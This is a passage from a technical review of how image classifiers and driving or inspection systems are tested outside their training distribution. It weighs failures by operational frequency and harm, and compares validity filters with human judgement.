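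*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. On altered counting pictures, it was right 15.1% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the familiar version 84.5% of the time. On altered industrial pictures, however, it was right 85.1% of the time. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the task, and the rate on counting should not be assumed for other tasks.

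Robots can rely on shortcuts of this kind too. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) studies models that control a robot using a camera image and a written instruction. The models still scored highly on a standard set of tasks without the instructions. Where a scene had only one usual task, the image was enough to identify it. When given a different instruction, the models still tended to carry out the task they had practised. A standard test that always pairs the scene with its usual task would not reveal this.

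A sceptic can accept all of these results and still object that finding a flaw in a model does not show that the model is hazardous. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, and miscounting an animal's legs harms nobody. Even the star and moon network would work perfectly in a setting where stars and moons never moved.

The objection is sound, but the diagnosis can still show engineers where to look. If a test shows that a network recognises cows by the grass around them, engineers can check whether the operational domain includes cows on roads or beaches, and then collect photographs of those. The robot controllers need less of this further work, because a person who changes an instruction in a familiar room is using the machine normally, and the system already has to handle that unfamiliar combination. Before treating failures on blurred or artificial images as hazards, engineers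 also need evidence that the failures recur under natural conditions.

### A familiar object in an unfamiliar pose

An input can be out-of-distribution even when it shows only familiar objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested this with 30 detailed 3D models of objects found in traffic, including school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights. They first rendered each object from ordinary viewpoints. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labelled 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering did not cause the later failures.

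The researchers then rotated each object at random and moved it around the scene, under three levels of lighting. For the median object, the network was right on 3.09% of the images. When an object started in a pose that the network had labelled correctly, tilting it forward or backward by about 8 degrees was typically enough to change the label.

Other networks shared most of these failures. Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet misclassified more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. YOLOv3, which locates objects in a scene and was trained on different photographs, misclassified 75.5% of them. Alcorn and colleagues also found real photographs of objects in poses that Inception-v3 could not recognise, such as an overturned school bus.

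They argue that rejecting an unfamiliar image is the wrong response here. An overturned bus is still a bus and should be labeled as one, whereas a fish shown to a cat classifier fits none of its labels. Rejecting the image also isn't enough for a self-driving car, which needs to estimate at least some properties of whatever is in front of it to limit the damage.

The experiment gave every orientation an equal chance, whereas nearly all buses on a road are upright, so the 3% figure is not an estimate of how often a car would fail. The experiment also varied the distance, and correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera, so some of the failures probably came from pictures in which the object was very small. Alcorn and colleagues themselves describe classifying an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task, because some views don't contain enough information to identify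 the object.

A later experiment addressed that problem by testing people on the same images. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used images of 51 objects without backgrounds and asked people and models to choose between two labels for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones.

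The 67.1% makes the classifiers look worse than they are. The researchers selected almost half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled them. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%. They scored 91% to 100% when the researchers rotated the objects by only 10 degrees, so the extreme sensitivity that Alcorn and colleagues found may not apply to newer networks. But the two tests are hard to compare directly, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among a thousand.

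Three models from 2024 made uneven progress on larger rotations. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 97.7%, close to the human result, while GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%. Gemini's result shows that a model can largely overcome this weakness. A team needs to test the particular model it plans to use, because results for other models may be much better or worse.

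People's accuracy also depended heavily on how long they saw the object. When they saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, about the same as the classifiers'. This complicates the definition of a valid input as one that a competent person could confidently label, because whether a person can label it may depend on how long they look. A test team with unlimited time might accept a picture that a driver would misread at a glance.

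Retraining on unusual poses did not solve the problem in the earlier experiment. Alcorn and colleagues added images of their 30 objects in random poses to the training data of AlexNet, an older classifier. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned how the 30 objects look when rotated. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) also found that adding altered training images was not an easy fix. Developers would need either a very large number of photographs of objects in unusual poses or a large collection of high-quality 3D models, which did not then exist.

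Driving also presents familiar, upright objects in unfamiliar arrangements. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a video of a motorbike riding against oncoming traffic. When asked what was unusual, Google's Gemini-3-Flash missed the motorbike and described an illegal U-turn by a white car that was driving normally. One example cannot establish an error rate, but a self-driving car could plausibly meet this situation and would need to respond quickly.

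The hardest objection to answer is that testing rare cases takes time away from common ones. A team that spends a month rendering images of overturned buses has a month less to work on rain at dusk, which causes trouble far more often. Even Geirhos and colleagues, who want out-of-distribution tests to become standard, acknowledge that many possible tests are uninteresting and that time is limited. Evidence that a weakness exists is therefore not enough to make it a top priority.

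### Treating the gap as a class of defect

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, offer a way to narrow the search. In conventional software, defect-based testing begins with a known type of mistake, called a defect class, such as division by zero. Testers work out which inputs would trigger it and try those instead of random ones. They may also use a fitness function, which scores a test higher the more problems it reveals.

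Sahu and Carlan propose a class of defect in training data that covers inputs that are "out of distribution" but within the operational domain. For example, a training set without snow would have this defect if the carmaker had promised that its sign reader works in snow. The network might still read snowy signs correctly, but the carmaker would have no grounds for assuming so, and testers would have a reason to try snow.

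This is a better basis for testing than asking for strange inputs in general, because it excludes static unrelated to the operational domain. It also reverses how a distribution filter is used, since the snowy stop sign that the filter would discard becomes one of the most useful tests.

Sahu and Carlan find such gaps with a measure called k-projection scenario coverage. They label each image with its conditions, such as the weather and the lighting, and the measure identifies combinations that the test set lacks. It checks combinations of only a few conditions at a time, which keeps the list of possible gaps manageable even though the number of possible images is endless. For example, five conditions with four possible values each produce 1,024 complete combinations but only 160 pairs of values, and each image covers ten of those pairs.

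Sahu and Carlan applied their process to a stop sign recogniser and to a network that finds railway tracks in images. Both networks scored worse on the enlarged test sets, which they take as evidence that the new images had exposed weaknesses. That inference needs some care, because any difficult images will lower a score, even ones the car or train would never encounter. A fitness function based on errors alone would also give static the highest score. The inference therefore depends mainly on the condition that inputs belong to the operational domain, which someone has to check separately.

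The measure can also suggest combinations that are possible but very rare. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and advise testers to consider how likely such a scene is and how hard it would be to photograph. They leave it to safety engineers to argue which defect classes are safety-critical.

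## The case for judging each failure by exposure and harm

Conventional software also has more faults than anyone can fix, so reliability engineers rank them by how often they cause failures. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many failures as removing 100 of these rare faults (0.2 a year compared with 0.02).

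Like a list of faults, a test generator's list of failures shows what can go wrong but not how often it will, because the generator searches for failures. Zhao compares this kind of testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to difficult manoeuvres. A driving examination instead judges how the learner will drive on real roads. Judging a failure outside the training distribution therefore means asking how often the system will receive such inputs and how much harm would follow.

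### Weighting failures by frequency

Engineers describe expected use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive in operation. The operational domain specifies which conditions the system should handle, but not how common each one is. The profile can differ from the training distribution. For example, a carmaker might collect equal numbers of images of each road sign so that the network learns them all, although drivers pass some signs far more often than others.

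Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the operational profile to neural networks. They divide the input space into $m$ small regions called cells. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong. The chance of a wrong answer on the next input is then

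$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \lambda_i$$

Here is an example with invented figures for a sign reader. Any sign that the network reports for noise counts as a failure.

| Cell | Frequency | Failure rate | Contribution to $\lambda$ | Failures per million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0.999 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 | about 100 |
| Fog | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 500 |
| Random noise | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |

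The total is about 600 failures per million images, and fog causes five-sixths of them. A team that tested 1,000 images from each cell would probably find no failures in ordinary conditions, about 500 in fog and 1,000 on noise. A simple count would therefore rank noise first, although the weighted sum ranks fog first. Halving the failure rate in fog would prevent 250 failures per million images, while eliminating all failures in ordinary conditions would prevent only 100.

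Noise is negligible here only because we assume it is rare, and that assumption needs justification. If the camera breaks down and outputs static for one hour in every 10,000, the frequency of noise is 0.0001, and noise causes as many failures as ordinary conditions do.

### Adding the harm

Some wrong answers do much more harm than others. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply each term by $s_i$, the average harm from a failure in that cell. If a failure in fog does ten times as much harm as one in ordinary conditions, fog contributes 50 times as much to the total instead of five. At a frequency of one in a billion, a failure on noise would have to do five million times as much harm as one in ordinary conditions for noise to contribute as much as fog.

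Carmakers already reason in a similar way. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). Controllability is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm.

The harm also depends on the type of error. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign detector that causes a safety violation only if it misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. A log that records only "failure" does not show whether the system missed a hazard or intervened needlessly. Salako and Muhammad find that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously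 can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

A single total can also hide rare disasters among many trivial errors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its few failures are catastrophic. It can also be unreliable but safe if it fails often without hurting anyone. Zhao therefore suggests keeping levels of severity distinct, for example by setting a separate limit on the probability of serious failures.

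Dong and colleagues trace how a wrong label could lead to physical harm in an underwater robot that inspects structures such as pipelines. They examine the data passing between the robot's components and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. For example, a misclassified object can disrupt the robot's navigation and bring it too close to a structure. Engineers can also work backwards through the tree from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable misclassification rate. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such records may be lacking.

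### Estimating frequencies and failure rates

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They split the square into 62,500 cells, small enough that all the points in a cell should share a label. They estimated frequencies with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on every data point and adds them together. They estimated failure rates by checking the network's answers on random points in each cell.

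The estimated chance of failure was 0.49%, compared with 0.30% when every cell had equal weight. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, which ran through a part of the square where inputs were common. The estimate is less certain than it looks. The paper reports an upper confidence limit of 0.4899%, but its formula and published variance put the limit near 0.9%, so either the variance or the limit is misreported.

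Images have too many pixels for this approach, so the researchers used an autoencoder to compress each MNIST digit into eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph into 16. They estimated frequencies from those numbers. To estimate failure rates, they rebuilt images from them, made random changes to the pixels and counted the errors. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes.

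| Network | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated chance of failure per input |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

These columns should roughly agree, because Dong and colleagues assume that their data represents the operational profile, which makes the error on ordinary test images an estimate of the chance of failure in use. But for ordinary training, their method's estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error on MNIST and nearly four times higher on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that rebuilt images can be easier or harder to recognise than the originals. Another is the assumption that all pixel changes within a cell are equally likely, which would be true of few cameras. The choice of column matters to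 a developer, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled the error on real photographs while reducing the estimated chance of failure by more than two-thirds.

The method was more convincing on a medical model that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The model has only 11 inputs, and the method's estimate agreed with the result of drawing 100,000 random samples.

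### Searching where use is frequent

Frequency can also guide the search for failures. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, argue that test generators waste effort on failures that rarely occur in use. Their tool scores each seed by multiplying its estimated frequency by a prediction of how easily small changes to it will make the network fail. It then searches for failures near the highest-scoring seeds.

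They tested the new tool on five image datasets and, for two of them, compared it with the distribution-aware method of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa. On digits, 99.3% of the failures the new tool found passed Dola and colleagues' validity filter, compared with 22.5% of those the older method found. On house numbers, the figures were 100% and 11.3%. The older method also changed images so much that some may no longer have matched their original labels.

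Retraining gave more mixed results. House number networks retrained on 50,000 failures found by the new tool correctly classified 91% of a fresh set of barely altered images that had fooled the original networks, compared with 18% for networks retrained on failures from the older method. The comparison probably favours the new tool, because the fresh images were the kind it generates. Accuracy on ordinary house numbers also fell from about 95% to 81%. Judged by exposure, that is a bad trade unless the altered images are common in use. Networks retrained on only 500 failures lost about one point of ordinary accuracy and still classified 51% of the altered images correctly.

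### Where the frequencies come from

Huang and colleagues assume that inputs in use follow the training distribution. Under that assumption, judging failures by exposure gives much the same answers as filtering them by the training distribution. If a carmaker's training set has no pictures of fog, the estimated frequency of fog will be close to zero, and the 500 failures per million images will add almost nothing to the sum.

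The profile therefore needs a source other than the training set. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with help from experts, using records from similar products, or updating the profile from the inputs the system receives in operation. Estimating the profile is easier than collecting more training examples because nobody has to label the images. A carmaker could use weather records for the roads its cars will travel to estimate how often they will drive in fog.

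The rarest conditions are still the hardest to estimate, although they may cause most of the harm. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, deal with this by giving each frequency as an interval. If $m$ of $M$ logged inputs fell in a cell, the interval is

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \leq p \leq \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

A larger value of $s$ makes the interval wider and so more cautious. With $s = 1$ and a log of 1,000 images, none showing fog, the frequency of fog could be anything from zero to about 0.001, so fog might cause between zero and 500 failures per million images. If 100 of 100,000 logged images show fog, the interval shrinks to between 0.00100 and 0.00101. If the risk is tolerable even at the upper end, a team can reasonably set the failure aside. Otherwise it needs more records or a better network.

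Tunctürk and colleagues tried the approach on a system in which three language models read chemical hazard statements and vote on the answer. When they fixed the share of substances with a single hazard statement at 20%, the possible failure rates spanned 2.6 percentage points. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points, so uncertainty about the models mattered more than uncertainty about use. But both of their cells were common, so the result may not hold for a cell as rare as fog.

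Rare conditions are also difficult to test at random, since 1,000 typical images would include only about one of fog. Zhao describes importance sampling, in which testers use more of the rare inputs and then reduce their weight in the final sum. Test generators could supply these inputs, but only if the testers know how the generator's sampling differs from real use. If a generator searches for the foggy images most likely to fool the network, the measured failure rate in fog will be much too high.

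### When use changes

A profile that is accurate when engineers write it can be wrong a year later. If the carmaker starts selling in a region where fog is ten times as common, the chance of failure rises from about 0.0006 to 0.0051, even though the network is the same. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim state the conditions it covers and which changes require a new assessment. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile during operation and using software that detects sudden changes. Kläs and colleagues allow the chance of use outside the intended scope to grow over time, and assume that the network fails on every input outside that scope.

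Averages per image can mislead even if the profile stays the same, because fog arrives in long stretches. A network that misreads half of all foggy images at random will probably read a sign correctly in at least one of several frames, while a network that misreads half of the signs in every frame where they appear has the same average but misses those signs entirely. Zhao warns that neighbouring miles of driving share weather, roads and traffic, so assessors can't assume that failures are independent. Counting encounters with signs instead of individual images would remove part of the problem.

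### Attackers do not follow the profile

An attacker can make a rare input common. For example, someone might find a pattern that would appear by chance on one sign in a billion, print it on a sticker and put it on a stop sign. Every car on that road would then encounter it.

Failures that random changes rarely cause can still be easy to find with a deliberate search. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with the ordinary MNIST network, random pixel changes of up to 0.3 caused errors less than once in 2,000 tries. But DeepFool, a program that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, needed a change of only about 0.2 on average.

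This objection limits what an operational profile can justify. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that security analysis has to consider a malicious actor, whereas reliability analysis can assume normal use. Zhao accordingly asks for a separate security argument. A failure's low frequency can be a good reason to set it aside when estimating reliability, but does not stop someone from causing it deliberately.

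### Drawing the cells

The method also depends on how engineers divide the inputs. Dong and colleagues could check every cell in their square, but dividing each pixel of a 28 by 28 image just as finely would produce about $10^{1880}$ cells. Nearly all would contain no data.

Empty cells are a serious weakness because many of the disputed test failures would fall in them. In the square, Dong and colleagues took the network's own most common answer as the correct label for an empty cell, so a cell where the network is consistently wrong would appear reliable. This may help explain why they estimated a 0.49% chance of failure when the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong. They acknowledge the problem and suggest asking people to label such cells, which would work for a foggy stop sign but not for static.

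Zhao points out another drawback of cells based on pixels, which is that two images with only small pixel differences may call for different responses. For vehicles, he describes a profile of the operational domain plus probabilities for routes, weather, traffic and other conditions. Engineers can count how often such conditions occur, but the cells are much broader than pixel-based ones. A cell labelled "fog" includes thin mist, in which a network might fail 1% of the time, and dense fog, in which it might fail 99% of the time. If the two are equally common in the assessment, the average is 50%, and a car sold where nearly all the fog is dense will fail in fog about twice as often as predicted.

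## Whether a validity filter can tell which failures belong to the operational domain

An engineer can safely set a failure aside if the system will never receive the kind of input that caused it. A validity filter would easily find these failures if it discarded the images outside the operational domain. But the usual filters compare each image with the training data rather than with a description of the domain, and researchers then check the results against human judgement. A team that trusts such a filter therefore assumes that it discards the images people can't recognise, and that the system will never meet such images.

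### How often filters agree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared two filters with human judgement. They ran five generators (DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus) on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each produced 100 failures for digits, 100 for house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet. To save computing time, the researchers started only from images of a 5 or a pizza. They recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that it belonged to none. The researchers dropped every image on which the two disagreed about validity.

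Both filters use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa built DAIV, which needs foreign images to set its threshold. SelfOracle, which other researchers designed for self-driving cars, needs only the training images. It fits a curve to their reconstruction errors and sets the threshold so that it would reject only one ordinary image in 10,000.

On average, the filters accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a filter that accepted every image would have scored 88% by the same calculation, because people recognised most of the images.

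| | Images people recognised (819) | Images people did not recognise (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded by DAIV | 216 | 40 |
| Discarded by SelfOracle | 107 | 29 |

People recognised 84% of the images that DAIV discarded and 79% of those that SelfOracle discarded. Nearly all of SelfOracle's mistaken rejections were DeepXplore's digits or DeepJanus's house numbers. A filter can therefore work well with one generator and badly with another, and a team needs to check it on images from the generator it uses.

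### How a filter can get almost everything wrong

DeepXplore's digits are the clearest example. The assessors agreed on 93 of the 100 images, recognising a digit in 75 and seeing none in the other 18. DAIV discarded 65 of the 75 recognisable images and kept all 18 of the others, so it was right about only 10 of the 93. SelfOracle did little better. It discarded 60 recognisable images and kept the same 18, so it was right about 15.

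A tester who used DAIV would have been left with 28 images, 18 of them unrecognisable. The 65 images it discarded were all recognisable. About 92% of the recognisable images still showed a 5, so most of the discarded ones were real mistakes by the classifier. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because all 18 unrecognisable images scored better than the 65 discarded ones. Any threshold strict enough to remove one of the 18 would still have removed all 65.

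Riccio and Tonella attribute the mistaken rejections to the background. Every digit in the training set has a completely black background, whereas DeepXplore can change any pixel and often leaves the background slightly grey. A person ignores the grey, but the autoencoder has never learned to reproduce it, so its reconstruction error is high.

The unrecognisable images that the filters kept need a different explanation. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show how an autoencoder can rebuild such a strange input well. Suppose that every training point lies on the diagonal of a plane, so its two coordinates are equal and lie between 0 and 1. An autoencoder that can store only one number will learn to store the average of the coordinates and output it twice:

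$$(x_1, x_2) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = m \;\rightarrow\; (m, m)$$

The point (0.4, 0.6) is close to the training data, but the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.01. The point (100, 100) is far from the data, but the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly because it is also on the diagonal. A filter based on this error would therefore rank the distant point as more normal than the nearby one. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder has this flaw, and their experiments show that nonlinear ones can have it too.

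Blank images probably also pass the filter more easily because they are simple. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that generative models gave images of a single colour a higher likelihood than any of the real datasets in the comparison, and that likelihood fell as images became more complex. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in a newer type of generative model, so using a newer model won't necessarily fix the problem. None of these papers tested DAIV on DeepXplore's images, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

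### Why filters accept too much on complex images

On ImageNet, the filters made the opposite error: they accepted all 80 images, including six that human assessors rejected as unrecognisable. Two of the six came from DeepXplore and four from Sinvad. The assessors rejected 40% of the Sinvad images on which they agreed, but they agreed on only ten and disagreed about the other ten.

This happens because ImageNet's photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to reproduce a huge range of edges and textures. It can then rebuild almost any picture made of them, even if the picture as a whole makes no sense. DAIV had a further problem because its foreign images were photographs of celebrities' faces. The autoencoder rebuilt many of these well too, so the scores for faces and ImageNet photographs overlapped heavily and no threshold could separate them.

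A larger test on driving images supports this explanation. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a car's camera was likely to record each generated image. People rejected all 100 of Sinvad's images, which were extremely blurred. DAIV accepted all 100, as did DeepSVDD, a filter that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data. Another distance-based filter accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's driving images, all of which people had accepted.

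### When the image is valid but its label has changed

A filter that perfectly matched human judgments of validity would still accept images whose correct label has changed, such as the house number 5 that Sinvad turned into a clear 1. Such an image may be well within the operational domain, since some houses are numbered 1, but the recorded failure is a false alarm.

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happened. This table gives the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label.

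| Generator | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

The average for house numbers was only 38%. Filters don't solve this problem, as Sinvad's results show. People agreed on 74 of its 100 house number images and recognised a number in 67, but only about six still showed a 5. Both filters accepted all 74 because they check whether an image resembles a house number, not which number it shows. A tester who counted all 100 images as failures would greatly overstate the classifier's error rate.

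The 38% may overstate how often the digit really changed. House number photographs are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label, so people may have misread some of them.

Label changes probably make up a larger share of reported failures when the classifier is accurate. An accurate classifier makes few real mistakes near a typical seed, so a generator that keeps searching is more likely to turn the digit into a different one before it finds a real mistake. This is consistent with an earlier experiment by Riccio and Tonella, in which failures were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was high-quality.

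More powerful generators have reduced the problem for some images. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used 364 assessors to compare three kinds of image generator. The newest kind, a diffusion model, builds an image by gradually removing noise. With small changes, it produced 71 failures on pizza, and 65 of them were valid and still showed a pizza. For teddy bears, only 39 of 86 failures were valid and still showed a teddy bear. House numbers remained difficult for every generator. The best one produced 83 failures. People recognised a number in 30 of them and the original number in 15.

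Testers can check for both kinds of false alarm with one question. Assessors in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class, so they would reject a clear 1 made from a 5. This question takes assessors no longer to answer than one about validity alone.

### Training a filter on human judgements

If distance from the training data is a poor guide to what people recognise, a filter could learn from people's answers instead. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built such a filter from VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They kept most of its weights fixed and trained a new final stage to label images as valid or invalid. For digits and house numbers, they used the images and human answers that Riccio and Tonella had collected. They also generated 480 new ImageNet images and had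 96 more assessors judge them. They trained the filter on 70% of the images and tested it on the rest.

| Filter | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal agreed with people more often than any other filter on all three tasks. One of the other filters was GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025 that can describe pictures. It received a written definition of validity but no examples, and it accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's slightly noisy digits, although people had recognised every digit on which they agreed with each other.

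The improvement is smaller compared with accepting every input, which would score about 96% on the digits and 81% on the house numbers. It almost disappears for generators that the filter was not trained on. When Maryam and colleagues left each generator out of the training data in turn, DeepNaqqal averaged 96.0% on digits and 81.9% on house numbers.

The results behind those averages vary by generator. For DeepJanus's house numbers, DeepNaqqal scored 73.7% without training on any of that generator's images, compared with about 61% for accepting everything. But for Sinvad's house numbers it scored 82.6%, compared with about 91% for accepting everything. A team that adopts a new generator should therefore have people label some of its images and retrain the filter. A small number of labels may be enough, because using only a tenth of the training images lowered the VGG16-based filter's accuracy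 by just 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Someone still has to check whether the label has changed, because DeepNaqqal doesn't.

A filter that compares each altered image with its original can check more. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for SmartInside AI, whose software looks for defects in power equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how its software would perform in Canadian weather, so it used an image generator to add rain, fog and snow. Two trained labellers rejected distorted images. Experts then checked that any defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and that no new one had appeared. Only 54.2% of the images passed.

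The filter calculates 13 measures of the difference between each pair of images and asks a person when it is unsure. It reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures include the images that people labelled, but they are far above the 54.2% accuracy of accepting everything. The autoencoder's error had a correlation of 0.02 with human judgement. Ghobari and colleagues think this is mainly because they had not adapted the autoencoder's design to the power equipment images. A company without the expertise to do that could easily end up with an equally uninformative filter.

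### What people cannot recognise can still occur

Even a filter that perfectly reproduced human judgements of validity would not identify the inputs outside the operational domain. One of SmartInside AI's snow images shows a white-out so dense that experts could not have found a defect in it, so Ghobari and colleagues classify it as invalid. This makes sense when measuring how accurately the software finds defects, because nobody can tell from the image whether there is one. But the company was testing for Canadian weather, which includes white-outs. If the software reported "no defect" for such a photograph, a cracked insulator could stay in service. The software should report that it cannot tell, and the discarded image is a good test of whether it does.

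The driving study has a similar problem. To decide whether a camera was likely to record an image, Zhang and colleagues had people consider whether they could see the road clearly and steer with confidence. In dense fog, people would answer no, even though cars do encounter it. A safety engineer needs to know separately whether a scene can occur and whether a person could drive in it, but this test combines the two.

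Some of DeepXplore's unrecognisable digits raise the same issue. Some are almost white, and a car's camera can produce an almost white image when the car leaves a dark tunnel and sunlight overwhelms the sensor. DAIV and SelfOracle kept all of the unrecognisable digits, which would be useful for testing how a system responds to a blinded camera. But they kept them by accident, and a filter that matched human judgement more closely would have discarded them.

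Engineers could include a minimum visibility in the definition of the operational domain, so that a white-out falls outside it. They would then have a clear reason not to demand a correct label in a white-out. But a white-out can still occur while the system is running, so the system still needs a safe response to poor visibility.

An image that people can recognize may also be outside the operational domain. People can easily read a Chinese speed limit sign, for example, but it is outside the domain of a European car. When a test adds a named condition such as heavy snow, a record of how the generator made the image would be a better guide than its appearance, because an engineer can look up whether the domain includes that condition, whatever the filter decided. Sinvad leaves no such record, because the numbers it changes don't correspond to weather, lighting or any other condition in the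 domain's description. Someone has to look at each of its images and judge whether the system's camera could ever record it.

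## What happens at the edge of the operational domain

An engineer can usually tell that a picture of static is outside the operational domain and that a sunny road is inside it, but pictures near the limit are harder to classify. Failures on them also count for more when a team weighs failures by exposure, because a car approved for light fog will eventually drive into fog slightly thicker than the approved limit.

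### Why systems cross the limit

Engineers write the limits of a domain in words and ranges. Words can be ambiguous. Dario and colleagues, for example, require "clear daylight" for their runway detector, which doesn't settle when dusk begins. Ranges are more exact, but someone has to choose them and may later change them. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a set of runway images for training such detectors, defines a normal landing as one in which the aircraft rolls no more than 10 degrees to either side. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, allows up to 30 degrees when the aircraft is more than 4.5 kilometres from the runway. If a detector misses the runway from five kilometres away while the aircraft is rolling by 20 degrees, the failure is outside the 2023 limits but inside the 2026 ones, although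 the image and the network are the same.

Training data also tends to be scarce near the limits of the operational domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data is too expensive or too dangerous to collect, and conditions at the edge of what a system can handle are often dangerous. For example, few pilots would fly a steeply banked approach just to photograph the runway.

A moving system can't stop the moment it reaches a limit, either. If a car travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at a steady rate $a$, it covers a distance of

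$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 40 miles an hour takes about 58 metres and five and a half seconds to stop, assuming one second to react and moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared. If it detects thick fog only on entering it, it will drive those 58 metres outside its domain, relying on its network the whole way. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop and has to climb away. The network therefore needs to keep working for some distance beyond the limit of its domain, even though its requirements may end at that limit.

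### A training set that was one-third outside the domain

Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on images from LARD. They checked each image against the "landing cone", a set of six ranges for the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and sideways angles of approach, and its roll, pitch and yaw. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, were within all six ranges. The dataset had no record of weather, so the count covers only the aircraft's position and attitude.

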